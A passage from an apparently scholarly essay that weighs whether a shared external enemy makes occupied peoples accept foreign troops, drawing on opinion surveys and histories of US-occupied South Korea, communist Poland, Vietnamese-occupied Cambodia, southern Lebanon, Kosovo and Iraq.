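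In December 1945 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed on a trusteeship, under which four powers would supervise Korea for up to five years before it became independent. Country Studies' *South Korea Under United States Occupation, 1945-48* describes this plan as humiliating to Koreans, and says that they had welcomed the Americans warmly but then cooled toward them.

Trusteeship had been an American idea, but on 27 December the newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* reported that the Soviet Union wanted it and that the United States wanted immediate independence. How this mistake arose is still unclear. The report helped conservatives direct anger over trusteeship at Moscow, and so did Korean communists when they came out in favour of the plan a week later. But the report didn't make Koreans more willing to wait for independence under the Americans.

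### The surveys and Richard Robinson

The American military government surveyed opinion in Korea, as the one in Germany did. About 70 per cent of respondents in 1946 supported right-wing leaders or parties, according to *1946년 미군정의 여론조사에 나타난 한국인의 사회인식* (2018), a Korean study of the surveys. An overwhelming majority opposed trusteeship. Respondents also objected strongly when the Soviet Union tried to exclude the conservative leaders Syngman Rhee and Kim Ku from the talks on Korea's future.

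Some scholars think these results lean to the right because the military government did. The Korean study argues in response that the Americans were backing a coalition of moderates at the time and were themselves wary of the far right. Even so, a leftist might have hesitated to speak openly to an interviewer from a government whose police were arresting leftists.

Koreans could also support conservative politicians without wanting an American economic system. The same study finds that respondents rejected extreme communism and extreme capitalism, and favoured nationalizing Japanese companies. In the summer of 1946, the military government asked some 8,500 people which system they preferred, and 70 per cent chose socialism, 14 per cent capitalism and 7 per cent communism. Many Koreans evidently distrusted the Soviet Union without sharing American aims. These figures do not show how many wanted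 the Americans to stay.

The best evidence on that point comes from Richard Robinson, a young American officer who arrived in November 1945 and worked in the military government's opinion bureau. Chung (2020) says in *From Occupation to War* that Robinson often travelled outside Seoul, unlike most officials at headquarters. Robinson warned his superiors that men with a pro-Japanese past ran the police and that American support for Rhee was alienating many Koreans. His superiors rejected his proposals for reform.

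Few journalists were likely to report such criticism. In *The American Press and the Rise of Authoritarianism in South Korea 1945-1954*, Elliott (2016) finds that most American correspondents in the region deferred to the military authorities, who also restricted their reporting. By Robinson's account, which Elliott cites, the army transferred him to its historical section after he reported that Koreans were deeply unhappy with the occupation. There he read high-level reports that he believed contained deliberate falsehoods about conditions in the country.

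In March 1947 Robinson attacked the occupation in the American magazine *The Nation* under a false name. The army and the FBI investigated but could not prove he was the author. The army still assigned an agent to watch him, and he soon left Korea. In the army's official history he had written, borrowing Hodge's words, that the occupation was "reasonably successful". He later called that history a collection of half-truths and said he had written under orders not even to imply criticism of anything American. He drafted his own account, "Betrayal of a Nation", in 1947 but never found a publisher.

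Robinson had a grievance, and his transfer may not have been a punishment. Chung notes that Robinson's new supervisor wanted to promote him and that even Hodge praised his work. But Robinson's main finding is believable, because a large part of the population revolted in the autumn of 1946.

### The uprisings of autumn 1946

The immediate cause was American rice policy. In October 1945 the Americans lifted Japanese controls on the rice trade. Prices soared, rice disappeared from the shops, and in January 1946 the military government brought back compulsory collection, which Koreans remembered bitterly from the war. The first collection brought in only 13.6 per cent of the target. That August the government gave each farmer a fixed quota and, according to Kang, paid less than a fifth of what the rice cost to produce. Local boards that included police and large landowners set the quotas, so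 landlords could shift the burden onto their tenants.

Railway workers went on strike in September, and more than 250,000 workers joined them. On 1 October women and children in Daegu went to the city hall to demand rice. Police fired into a crowd and killed a protester. The next day students carried the body into the police station, and protesters freed the prisoners and took weapons. American troops accepted the students' demands and imposed martial law, but uprisings broke out in 37 towns in the surrounding provinces in the first ten days of October and continued across the south until mid-December. Kang cites estimates that about two million people took part in the strikes and uprisings, and that the casualties included more than 200 police officers and about 1,000 participants.

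The crowds attacked Korean policemen and officials and, less often, landlords, but no American officials. In Yeongcheon county they killed 20 landlords and 24 policemen or officials. Kang adds that direct attacks on the military government made up only about 2 per cent of all social movements during the occupation.

Kang attributes this pattern to Japanese rule, which had rewarded some Koreans for taking grain and labour from others. A labour activist Kang interviewed in 2008 remembered a village official who had chosen men for the wartime draft and spared his friends. After liberation, villagers beat the official with shovels and left him for dead in a rice paddy. The Americans gave him his job back, and in 1946 people attacked him again.

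These memories are more than sixty years old, but they help explain why the violence was so personal. Villagers may also have left the Americans alone for a simpler reason, which Kang's evidence does not rule out. They could overpower a few policemen, but attacking American soldiers would have brought in an army with tanks. The absence of such attacks is therefore weak evidence that people accepted American rule. At most, it shows that they acquiesced to the occupier while revolting against the Koreans who governed on its behalf.

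The Americans blamed the communists for the strikes and uprisings of 1946. Elliott describes briefings at which Hodge's spokesmen showed journalists captured documents, including a plan for an underground army of 500,000 men. Communists did help organize the strikes. But Moon, in *Korean Uprisings in 1946*, points to a statistical study that links the rural uprisings to disputes between tenants and landlords in the 1930s. Many of the grievances were older than the Korean Communist Party's revival in 1945, so the Americans were probably exaggerating a real threat. Treating the revolt as a Soviet project also gave them less reason to reform the police.

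### Who feared the Soviet Union

Among Koreans, conservatives came closest to sharing the American fear of the Soviet Union. The Korean Democratic Party represented landlords, businessmen and officials, who had particular reason to fear a communist takeover. It also wanted to avoid questions about who had collaborated with Japan, and fighting communism gave its members a more respectable cause.

Even so, conservatives wanted American troops only when it suited them. From mid-1946 Rhee campaigned for a separate southern government, and his supporters often called for both foreign armies to leave. In August 1948 he became president of the new Republic of Korea. The state was weak, and by May 1949 his government was asking the Americans either to keep their troops there or to publicly promise to defend the South. By then, both the northern threat and Rhee's stake in the southern state had grown.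 Foreign troops had also become less of a burden to him (a lower h in the decision rule), because they no longer kept him from power.

Refugees were the other large group with reason to fear the Soviet Union. According to Country Studies, 1.8 million people had come from the north by 1950, joining a southern population that had been just over 16 million in 1945. Some of the young men among them joined right-wing groups that fought the left in the streets. These refugees differed from those in the American zone of Germany, whose attitudes were much like their neighbours'. But many southerners had never met a Soviet soldier, and they knew foreign rule from Japan and then from the Americans.

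The occupiers were not strongly committed either. By December 1945 Hodge was so frustrated that he suggested both armies consider leaving and let the Koreans fight it out. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States had no strategic interest in keeping troops there. The last combat troops left in June 1949, which ended any chance of the guarantee Rhee wanted. American officials worried that a promise of protection would make him reckless enough to attack the North, and the ambassador made sure military aid arrived in small amounts.

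### The Soviet occupation of the North

The Soviet Union occupied the north until the end of 1948 and began with some advantages. Its officers removed Japanese officials at once and worked through the people's committees, which the Americans refused to recognize. In March 1946 the northern authorities took land from landlords without payment and gave it to farming families. These measures met popular demands for land and for a break with the colonial system, both of which the Americans put off.

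Northerners still had plenty to resent. Moon quotes a January 1946 report in which a Soviet officer, Lieutenant Colonel Fedorov, described daily looting and violence by soldiers who expected no punishment. Fedorov also criticized the Soviet grain purchases. One district had harvested 142,000 sacks of rice and needed 83,000 sacks of grain for food and seed. The Soviets planned to buy 133,000 sacks, which would have left 9,000. Distressed farmers were saying that "the Japanese took less". The report is more credible than propaganda from either zone because it was a Soviet officer's confidential complaint about his own side.

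Both occupiers took over a hungry country and mismanaged its grain, but the north had no revolt on the scale of the south's in 1946. In November 1945 students in the border city of Sinuiju protested against communist rule, and security forces killed about two dozen of them. Many opponents left after that. Time reported that thousands were trying to flee to the south, and took this as a sign that the Russians were making mistakes too. Those who stayed may have valued the land reform, feared the police, or both. Without surveys or free elections, we cannot tell how far the lack of a larger revolt reflected acceptance.

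### Jeju

The worst violence in the south before 1950 was on Jeju, a large island off the south coast. The island had a strong left, and Elliott notes that it was the only region to elect a leftist to the interim assembly in 1946. In March 1947 police fired on a crowd and killed six people. A general strike followed, and the authorities sent in more police and members of right-wing youth groups, many of them refugees from the north. The police and youth group members arrested and tortured islanders.

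On 3 April 1948 a few hundred guerrillas attacked police stations across the island of Jeju. They opposed the coming election for a separate southern government, which would make the division of Korea harder to undo. The election failed in two of the island's three constituencies because too few people voted. In October 1948 soldiers under orders to sail for Jeju mutinied at the port of Yeosu. The army then burned villages in Jeju's interior and killed many of their inhabitants. Most of the killing took place after the American occupation formally ended, although the Americans still had operational control of South Korean forces.

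The number of dead remains disputed. A South Korean government commission reported in 2003 that it had identified about 14,000 victims and estimated the full toll at 25,000 to 30,000, around a tenth of the island's people. Some estimates reach 60,000 or more. The commission's list is certainly incomplete, because whole families died and survivors risked punishment for decades if they spoke about the killings. The commission attributed most of the identified deaths to government forces and a smaller share to the guerrillas.

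Communists led the revolt, but few of the people the army killed can have been guerrillas. The authorities turned a shared external threat into an internal one by treating the island as an outpost of the enemy in the north, and many islanders were in danger from the soldiers who were supposed to protect them.

### Cumings and Millett

The American historians Bruce Cumings and Allan Millett interpret this violence differently. Cumings sees a popular revolution that began with the people's committees in 1945 and that the Americans crushed. In his view, the uprisings of 1946 came largely from ordinary Koreans, and the Korean War grew out of their suppression. Millett describes a struggle between rival Korean movements with incompatible plans for the country, and gives more weight to communist organization. He dates the start of the war to the Jeju revolt of April 1948. According to Elliott,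 both historians find that the United States made major errors in Korea.

Newer documents complicate Cumings's account. Moon cites a pamphlet dated 20 August 1945 in which Pak Hon-yong, the leader of the Korean communists, wrote that the country's domestic forces were too weak for a revolution and that the left could not control the movements springing up around it. Fedorov found no communists in northern villages and described one people's committee as almost entirely landowners and middle-class people. This evidence makes a nationwide socialist revolution less plausible, but it also weakens the American claim that communists directed the unrest, at least in its early stages.

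On either reading, the fear of communism united one side in a conflict among Koreans, but it did not unite the southern population behind the Americans.

### The invasion

North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950, a year after the last American combat troops had left. Seoul fell in three days. By August the North held most of the south except an area around the port of Busan. American-led forces recaptured Seoul in September, lost it again in January 1951 and took it back in March. Millions of southerners had now lived under the northern authorities, who executed opponents and conscripted young men. They had experienced for themselves the danger that Rhee and the Americans had been warning about.

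By the armistice of July 1953, more than 300,000 American troops were in Korea. A defence treaty followed that October, and the unrest of 1946 did not return. The invasion had given people strong reason to change their estimates in the decision rule. The attack had come after the Americans left, so the chance of conquest without them (q0) looked high. The Americans had then returned and driven the invaders out, so the chance of conquest with them there (q1) looked low. People also knew what defeat would mean.

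Korea is the closest American case to a test of what happens when the protector leaves, though the American withdrawal was not the only possible cause of the war. Communists had won the civil war in China in 1949, and Stalin had approved the North's attack. Rhee also wanted to unify Korea by force, and troops from both sides had been skirmishing along the border. Still, southerners could conclude that they were safer with American troops nearby without settling what had caused the war.

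Two other changes make it hard to say how much of the new support came from the invasion. First, South Koreans now had their own government. They were accepting an ally's troops, as most Japanese did after 1952, rather than rule by an American general. Second, much of the left was gone. Some leftists had fled north, and in the summer of 1950 southern police and soldiers executed suspected sympathizers, probably tens of thousands or more. A 1948 law had already made it dangerous to praise the North. American forces had also killed civilians, including refugees at the village of No Gun Ri in July 1950, but South Koreans could not safely discuss this for decades. Some of the apparent agreement in the 1950s therefore came from people keeping quiet because it was dangerous to object.

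### Support for American troops since the war

Later polls are better evidence because people could speak more freely by then. They show that support for the alliance outlasted most of the generation that fought, but varied with how people saw the North.

South Koreans feared North Korea less as their own country grew much richer, and a summit between the two countries' leaders in 2000 made war seem unlikely. In 2002 an American military vehicle ran over and killed two schoolgirls, and huge crowds protested after the soldiers responsible were acquitted. The Asan Forum's *South Korean Domestic Support for the US Alliance* cites a poll of January 2004 in which 39 per cent named the United States as the greatest threat to South Korea's security and 32 per cent named North Korea.

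Yet in a Gallup Korea survey from the early 2000s, reported by Stars and Stripes, 55 per cent of respondents opposed withdrawing American troops and 32 per cent favoured it, up ten points since 1992. A majority also expressed negative feelings about the United States. People could evidently dislike the United States and still want its protection, as in West Berlin, where many thought the Americans were mainly pursuing their own power.

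Support recovered as North Korea tested nuclear weapons and attacked the South again. By about 2016, The Asan Forum reports, around 90 per cent of South Koreans thought the alliance would be necessary in future. In another poll it cites, 76.9 per cent called the American troops necessary for the country's security, while 15.6 per cent said that they were unnecessary and caused social problems. Answers to two other questions varied by age in a way that memory of the war cannot explain:

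| Age group | The United States provides security, rather than making the crisis in Korea worse | South Korea should strengthen ties with the United States rather than China |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 60.3% | 63.9% |
| 30s | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| 40s | 58.7% | 43.5% |
| 50s | 66.4% | 51.8% |
| 60 and over | 69.3% | 55.5% |
| Everyone | 59.7% | 51.6% |

People in their twenties, who had no memory of the invasion, were more favourable than those in their thirties on both questions. They had grown up with a nuclear-armed North Korea, while many older people had formed their views during the struggle against military governments that the United States had supported. A new threat can apparently renew support that would otherwise fade with the memory of an old one. These polls are about a decade old or more, so opinion may have changed since. According to the Asan Forum, support for the alliance is likely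 to fall if Korea is ever reunified, unless people see some purpose in it besides defence against the North.

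## When the common enemy divided people or faded, 1945–2011

South Koreans kept wanting American troops partly because North Korea stayed dangerous. Elsewhere, the common enemy frightened only part of the population, or stopped frightening people while the foreigners were still there. If Edelstein is right, only people who feel protected by foreign troops should want them to stay, and they should change their minds once the danger has passed. Poland, Cambodia, southern Lebanon, Kosovo and Iraq support the first prediction better than the second. In several of these places, people wanted the foreigners gone while the danger was still there.

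### Poland and the land east of the Oder–Neisse line

After the Second World War the Allies moved Poland's borders westwards. The Soviet Union kept most of the eastern territory it had seized in 1939, and Poland received German land up to the rivers Oder and Neisse, about a third of the new country. Millions of Germans fled or were expelled, and Poles took their place. The Allies left the final border to a future peace treaty. East Germany accepted the new line in 1950, but West Germany did not, and associations of expelled Germans wanted the land back.

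The Soviet Union kept troops in Poland but ruled through Polish communists, so Poland was not under occupation in the strict sense. Edelstein leaves such countries off his list, partly because it would be hard to say when the occupation ended, if not in 1989.

Those communists often argued that Poland, lying between Germany and the Soviet Union, could only be safe as a Soviet ally. In *Na bagnetach trudno siedzieć. Kryzys legitymizacyjny PRL*, an essay on how the party tried to justify its rule, the Polish historian Kula (2015) writes that they did not need to add that Moscow would accept only an ally governed by communists. Władysław Gomułka, who led the party from 1956 to 1970, truly feared West Germany, but he also found the fear useful. The party leadership was furious when Poland's Catholic bishops wrote a conciliatory letter to their German counterparts in 1965. In 1968 it cited the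 German danger to justify joining the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Many Poles who disliked communism shared the worry about the border. ENRS's *Between Negotiation and Acceptance* describes how Catholic members of parliament from the Znak group also appealed to West Germany to recognize it. The historian Osękowski writes that people in the western province of Zielona Góra were always sensitive about Germany, mainly because they lived on land that had been German until 1945. Kula thinks settlers in the west probably supported the communists more in the first years after the war than people in central Poland did. The settlers had the most to lose if the border moved again.

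The threat was real but exaggerated, since West Germany claimed the land but had no realistic way of taking it by force. The Soviet Union was also offering protection from a dispute it had helped create by insisting on the new borders.

Kula writes that even where the fear was sincere, Poles' dislike of Germans did not turn into sympathy for their Soviet protector, and that they disliked communist East Germany too. Many believed that the Soviet Union was exploiting Poland economically. During the strikes of 1980, a story spread across the country that workers near Lublin had welded a locomotive to the tracks to stop food going east. Kula is drawing partly on his own memories here, and he admits that it is hard to know how far the party's arguments persuaded people.

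### After the treaty of 1970

On 7 December 1970 West Germany signed a treaty in Warsaw that accepted the Oder–Neisse line as Poland's western border, though a united Germany could in theory have reopened the question. Chancellor Willy Brandt knelt that day at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto. Polish censors kept the picture of him kneeling out of most newspapers, perhaps because it made West Germany look less threatening.

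Poland's Communist party had expected its treaty with West Germany to make it more popular. But less than a week after the treaty, the party raised food prices, and soldiers shot striking workers in the Baltic ports. Gomułka, the party's leader, lost his post before Christmas. In the south-eastern province of Rzeszów, people had taken the shortages in the shops as a sign of coming war, but they wondered whom Poland would fight if it was making a treaty with West Germany.

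Szymoniczek, in *Polska opinia publiczna wobec Niemiec i wydarzeń 1968 roku w Niemczech*, finds that propaganda in Poland's censored media cast West Germany as the villain for as long as the communists ruled. But this propaganda was becoming less persuasive. Komornicka (2024) argues that after 1968 the threat of intervention became an essential tool of Soviet control, as the other reasons for the alliance gradually weakened.

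By 1980, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging the Polish government, the Soviet Union had changed from protector to main danger. *Poczucie zagrożenia interesów narodowych i uprzedzenia etniczne* (Adamski 1991) reports four surveys that asked Poles whether the situation in the country endangered its independence and, if so, where the danger came from.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1984 | 1990 |
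|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a threat to independence (everyone) | 47.6% | 52.6% | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| *Of those who saw a threat:* | | | | |
| The Soviet Union | 49.6% | 36.0% | 23.0% | 17.1% |
| West Germany (in 1990, Germany) | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 41.0% |
| NATO, the West or the United States | 9.7% | 11.4% | 29.8% | 3.1% |
| Poland's internal situation | 4.9% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 16.4% |

In 1980 far more Poles named the Soviet Union than West Germany as the main threat to their independence. The question encouraged this answer by asking about the situation in the country when people were widely discussing a possible Soviet invasion. No matching survey exists from before 1970, so the figures cannot show how much the treaty reduced the fear of Germany. But they do show that few Poles saw West Germany as the main threat ten years after the treaty.

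The Polish communists then began presenting themselves as protectors against the Soviet Union. When General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, he said it had spared the country a "greater evil", which people understood to mean a Soviet invasion. According to Kula, surveys found that many Poles thought martial law justified because they feared either an invasion or anarchy. Minutes of a Soviet leadership meeting three days before martial law suggest that the leaders did not intend to send troops, but Poles could not have known this. Fear of an invasion may have helped Jaruzelski, but it was unlikely to make Poles grateful to Moscow.

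The German threat returned in 1990, just as Soviet control was ending. East and West Germany were about to unite, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was slow to confirm the border with Poland. In Adamski's survey that year, 68 per cent agreed that a united Germany would always be a threat to Poland's security, although 88 per cent accepted that Germans had a right to a single state. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, Poland's first non-communist prime minister since the 1940s, held off pressing for Soviet troops to leave while the border was unsettled. Germany confirmed the border by treaty that November, and Poland then pushed for the troops to leave. The last combat units left in 1992.

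Mazowiecki's delay is the clearest sign that the old argument was partly true. His government, which Moscow had not chosen, also saw some use in Soviet troops, but only for the few months until it had a signed treaty. The share of Poles who feared Germany then fell from 88 per cent in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2010, according to polls reported in The Local's *Poles no longer fear Germany* (2010), while half still feared Russia. The Polish pollster CBOS found that worries about losing independence also fell quickly after the Soviet Union broke up and Poland had its treaties with Germany.

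### Vietnam in Cambodia, 1979–1989

Cambodians had far stronger reasons than Poles to want protection. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975, had killed or starved to death perhaps 1.7 million people, around a fifth of the population. It had also raided across the Vietnamese border and massacred villagers. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, within two weeks. Many survivors were relieved, whatever they thought of the Vietnamese.

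Cambodians had long distrusted Vietnam. Vietnam had absorbed the Mekong delta, where many ethnic Khmer still lived, and had tried to rule Cambodia directly in the 1830s. The Khmer Rouge had encouraged this distrust and murdered people it accused of having "Vietnamese minds". In 1979 Cambodians feared that the Khmer Rouge would return, and many also feared that the Vietnamese would never leave.

Vietnam kept up to about 180,000 troops in Cambodia and set up a new government that included former Khmer Rouge officers who had fled the purges. The new authorities opened the Tuol Sleng prison in Phnom Penh as a museum, and from 1984 they held a yearly day of anger against Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader. They hardly needed to exaggerate the regime's crimes, because almost every family had lost someone. The Khmer Rouge was also still fighting, having regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese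 weapons and Thai help. In 1982 it joined two non-communist groups in a coalition that held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Since the fighters were Cambodians based partly in another country, the threat was both internal and external.

Cambodians had other reasons to resent the Vietnamese. Vietnamese advisers supervised the ministries. In 1981 the party leader and prime minister, Pen Sovan, showed too much independence, and the Vietnamese held him in Hanoi for ten years. Vietnamese settlers and fishermen arrived, and rumours exaggerated their numbers. From 1984 the government sent many thousands of Cambodians to clear forest and build defences along the Thai border to keep the Khmer Rouge out, and large numbers of them died there from malaria and mines.

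Nobody surveyed Cambodians about the Vietnamese occupation, and they could not safely criticize the government. The lack of a general uprising may mean they preferred Vietnam to the Khmer Rouge, but survivors of such a regime were probably also too weak and frightened to rebel.

The best indirect evidence comes from Cambodia's election of May 1993, which the United Nations organized. About nine in ten registered voters took part, even though the Khmer Rouge had threatened to disrupt the vote. The party that Vietnam had put in power reminded voters that it had saved them from Pol Pot, but it won 38 per cent of the vote, against 45 per cent for the royalist party, which had been allied with the Khmer Rouge in the 1980s. Many people voted for the royalists out of affection for the former king, Norodom Sihanouk, or in the hope of peace, so the result was not simply a verdict on Vietnam. But fear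 of the Khmer Rouge was evidently not enough to win the election for Vietnam's former partners.

Vietnam withdrew in September 1989 because the war was expensive, Soviet aid was shrinking and it wanted better relations with China and the West. The Khmer Rouge was still a threat. Within weeks it captured Pailin, a gem-mining town near the Thai border, though it never retook Phnom Penh. The Cambodian government had built its own army by then, so Cambodians no longer had to rely on the Vietnamese for protection.

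### Southern Lebanon after 1982

Soon after Israeli forces occupied southern Lebanon, they removed the group that villagers feared, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The PLO had moved most of its fighters to Lebanon after Jordan drove them out in 1970–71. They set up roadblocks, bullied villagers and attacked Israel, which shelled and bombed the area in return. Most villagers were Shia Muslims, and by early 1982 the main Shia militia, Amal, was fighting Palestinian groups.

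Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, and some Shia villagers greeted its soldiers with rice and flowers. Christians in the border area, some of whom had worked with Israel since the 1970s, had more lasting reasons to welcome them. By September the PLO's fighters had sailed from Beirut, and Israel had destroyed their bases in the south. But Israeli troops stayed because Israel wanted a friendly Lebanese government and a guarantee that the PLO would not return.

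The occupation soon became a heavy burden. Israeli troops detained thousands of people, many without trial, and roadblocks cut farmers off from their markets in Beirut. In October 1983 an Israeli convoy tried to drive through a crowd in Nabatieh marking Ashura, the most solemn Shia day of mourning. A riot broke out, and soldiers fired on the crowd. A senior Shia cleric then called on people to resist the occupation. Attacks multiplied, and in 1985 Israel pulled back to a strip along the border.

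Many Shia still feared the PLO when they turned against the Israeli occupation. From May 1985 Amal besieged Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut and the south, partly to stop PLO fighters from rebuilding their bases, and the fighting lasted about three years. Amal was attacking Israeli troops in the same period. Its members evidently wanted to keep the PLO out but now thought they could do it themselves. Shia may have stopped welcoming the Israelis both because the danger had shrunk and because they had another source of protection.

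Israel's presence also helped create a new enemy. Iranian Revolutionary Guards came to Lebanon in 1982 and trained Shia militants who became Hezbollah. Israel cited Hezbollah's attacks as the reason to stay in the border strip. Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister who ended the occupation in 2000, later said that Israel's presence had created the group. This provoked threat gave most Shia villagers no reason to want Israeli protection, because Hezbollah was attacking the occupier and its local allies, not them.

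For those allies it was a very good argument. The South Lebanon Army, a militia that Israel paid and armed, had Christian commanders but also included Shia and Druze soldiers, some of them conscripts. When Israel withdrew in May 2000, the militia collapsed, and about 6,000 of its members and their relatives fled to Israel. They had valued Israeli protection to the end, but by then some of them needed it mainly because they had worked for Israel.

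### Kosovo Albanians and Kosovo Serbs

In Kosovo, the same foreign troops were meant to protect two groups from each other. In the spring of 1999, Serbian forces drove some 850,000 ethnic Albanians out of the province while NATO bombed Serbia. That June the Serbian forces withdrew and a NATO-led force called KFOR moved in, with about 50,000 troops at first. The United Nations took over the government. Edelstein normally leaves out United Nations occupations because local people often welcome them, but he lists Kosovo as an occupation still in progress in 2004.

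Albanians greeted KFOR as liberators. They feared that Serbian forces would return, and KFOR stood between them and Serbia. Serbs feared Albanian revenge. After the war Albanians killed hundreds of Serbs and Roma, and well over 100,000 non-Albanians fled. Many of those who stayed lived in small enclaves behind KFOR checkpoints, and some could not go shopping without a military escort.

Surveys for the United Nations Development Programme in the 2000s regularly found that large majorities of Albanians were satisfied with KFOR and that most Serbs were not. Serbs in the enclaves needed the soldiers more than Albanians did, but KFOR belonged to the alliance that had bombed Serbia, and its troops had not stopped the revenge attacks on Serbs. In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serb areas across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, about 4,000 lost their homes, and in several towns KFOR troops failed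 to defend Serb houses and churches. People value protection when they believe it works and trust the protector, which may have little to do with how much they need it.

Albanians also distinguished between the soldiers who protected them and the foreigners who governed them. In the same surveys, their satisfaction with the United Nations administration fell sharply after 2002, while KFOR stayed popular. Fear of Serbia could justify KFOR's presence but not a foreign governor's power over schools and electricity. The administration also controlled the budget and the courts, and it would not say when Kosovo would become independent. In February 2007, United Nations police killed two demonstrators with rubber bullets at a protest for independence.

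The threat from Serbia faded after its president, Slobodan Milošević, fell from power in October 2000. Albanians did not then turn against KFOR the way the Shia had turned against Israel. One reason is that Serbia still claimed Kosovo, so they could imagine the danger returning. KFOR also did them little harm, because it did not take their land or hold large numbers of their sons in camps. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and most Albanians were happy for KFOR to remain. In northern Kosovo, where Serbs were the majority and rejected the new state, KFOR soldiers clashed with Serbs at barricades in 2011.

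### Kurds, Shia and Sunni Arabs in Iraq

Iraq provides the best survey evidence of how differently people can see the same army. American-led forces invaded in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein. His government had killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988 and crushed a Shia uprising in 1991, while Sunni Arabs held most of the power. ABC News' *Concern in Iraq Peaks Among its Sunni Arabs* (2004) compares the three groups using a February 2004 survey of 2,737 people across the country.

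| | Sunni Arabs | Shia Arabs | Kurds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invasion liberated Iraq, rather than humiliating it | 21% | 43% | 82% |
| Oppose the presence of coalition forces | 72% | 54% | 12% |
| Attacks on coalition forces are acceptable | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Coalition forces should leave now | 29% | 12% | 2% |

The people with the most to fear from Saddam's return were the friendliest to the foreigners, and those who had lost power were the most hostile. One weakness of the survey is that more than a fifth of respondents said only that they were Muslim, perhaps because identifying as Shia had been dangerous under Saddam. Their answers, however, closely resembled those of declared Shia.

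Fear of an outside enemy explains little of this. In the same survey, 64 per cent put public security first among priorities for the coming year, while only 1 per cent chose preventing an attack on Iraq from outside (ABC News, *While Ambivalent About the War, Most Iraqis Report a Better Life*, 2004). Edelstein argued in 2004 that Iraqis and Americans shared no enemy like the Soviet Union, and he expected the occupation to go badly.

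Kurds did have particular enemies in mind. Since 1991, American and British aircraft had kept Saddam's forces away from much of the Kurdish north, and Kurds had governed themselves there. They worried about a strong government in Baghdad and about Turkey, which was fighting Kurdish militants. The occupation also burdened them little, because few foreign troops patrolled the region and most of the violence happened elsewhere. In 2004 only 8 per cent of people there called local security their biggest problem, compared with 36 per cent in greater Baghdad. In the decision rule, Kurds had both a high value of protection and a low h, so we cannot tell from the surveys which mattered more.

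The formal occupation ended in June 2004, but about 140,000 American troops stayed, and most Iraqis other than Kurds became more hostile to them. ABC News' *2005 Poll* (2005) found that two-thirds of Iraqis opposed the foreign presence by late 2005, up 14 points from early 2004. *Iraqi Public Wants US Troops Out within a Year* (Cole, 2007) quotes a March 2007 poll in which 97 per cent of Sunni Arabs and 83 per cent of Shia opposed the presence, while 75 per cent of Kurds still supported it.

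The most revealing change was among Shia, who became more hostile to the Americans during 2006. In January that year 41 per cent of Shia approved of attacks on American forces, according to The Vindicator's *IRAQ Poll*, along with 88 per cent of Sunnis and 16 per cent of Kurds. By September, Global Policy Forum reports, strong majorities of both Shia and Sunnis approved. The danger that had made the Americans useful to Shia was largely gone, since Saddam was in prison by December 2003 and dead three years later, and Shia parties led the new government. But Sunni insurgents, including al-Qaeda in Iraq, were now killing Shia civilians in large numbers, so Shia should have become friendlier to the Americans if any threat could make people value a protector.

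Most Iraqis did not think the Americans were protecting them. In the March 2007 poll, they said by more than three to one that American forces were making security worse. Like many of the Japanese protesters of 1960, they could therefore see a growing danger as a reason for the Americans to leave. Many Iraqis also doubted the Americans would ever leave. WorldPublicOpinion's *Poll of Iraqis* found that Iraqis widely believed the United States planned permanent bases, and Global Policy Forum says that people who believed this were much more likely to approve of attacks. The belief may not have caused the hostility, since hostile people may be readier to believe the worst, but the link fits Edelstein's view that occupiers need a believable promise to leave.

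### Anbar, and the American departure

Sunni Arabs were the most hostile group, but a new enemy changed what some of them wanted. In Anbar, a mainly Sunni province west of Baghdad, al-Qaeda in Iraq had murdered tribal leaders and tried to impose its own rule. From 2006 many tribes turned against it and took American money and weapons to form local forces known as Awakening Councils.

The share of people in Anbar who wanted American forces to leave immediately fell from 76 per cent in August 2007 to 34 per cent in February 2008, according to ABC News' *Security Gains Reverse Iraq’s Spiral Though Serious Problems Remain* (2008). Yet nobody in the Anbar sample expressed confidence in those forces or thought the invasion had been right. Figures of exactly zero are suspicious in any survey, and some people may have been afraid to praise the Americans. Even so, some people in Anbar, like many South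 Koreans, apparently wanted help from an army they disliked.

The same survey allows a fairly direct test of the decision rule. Across Iraq, 46 per cent thought security would improve after an American withdrawal, and they were twice as likely as others to want the troops out immediately. Only 26 per cent supported the foreign presence, but 80 per cent wanted future American help against al-Qaeda in Iraq, 68 per cent wanted help with security against Iran, and 66 per cent against Turkey. Most Iraqis seem to have wanted American protection without the occupying army, as West Germans and Japanese had in the 1950s.

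In November 2008 the American and Iraqi governments agreed that all American troops would leave Iraq by the end of 2011. Violence had fallen steeply, which weakened the reason for the troops' presence and allowed Iraqi politicians to be firmer about a date. Kurdish leaders were the most open about wanting some troops to stay, but the two governments could not agree on legal immunity for those troops. The last American combat units left in December 2011. ABC News' *From the Iraq Polling Archive* (2014) notes that the network's polling in Iraq ended in 2009, so these surveys do not show whether ordinary Iraqis had second thoughts as the withdrawal date approached.

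The danger returned in June 2014, when Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul. The Iraqi government asked the United States for help, and American troops came back. In January 2020, after Islamic State had lost its territory and an American drone had killed an Iranian general in Baghdad, Shia members of the Iraqi parliament passed a non-binding resolution to expel foreign forces. Most Kurdish and Sunni Arab members stayed away, although Sunni Arab voters had been the most hostile to the Americans in 2004. Many Sunnis now had more reason to fear the Iran-backed Shia militias.

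## Testing the claim across many occupations, 2004 to the present

Single occupations can support opposite conclusions about common enemies. West Berlin fits Edelstein's argument well, while Okinawa fits it badly. Finding out whether a shared external threat usually helps requires counting the cases, including the failures and the occupations with no such threat. Edelstein did this in 2004 for the occupations since 1815 that met his definition. The apparently strong support for his argument depends almost entirely on eight occupations that began within three years of each other.

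### How Edelstein chose and judged his cases

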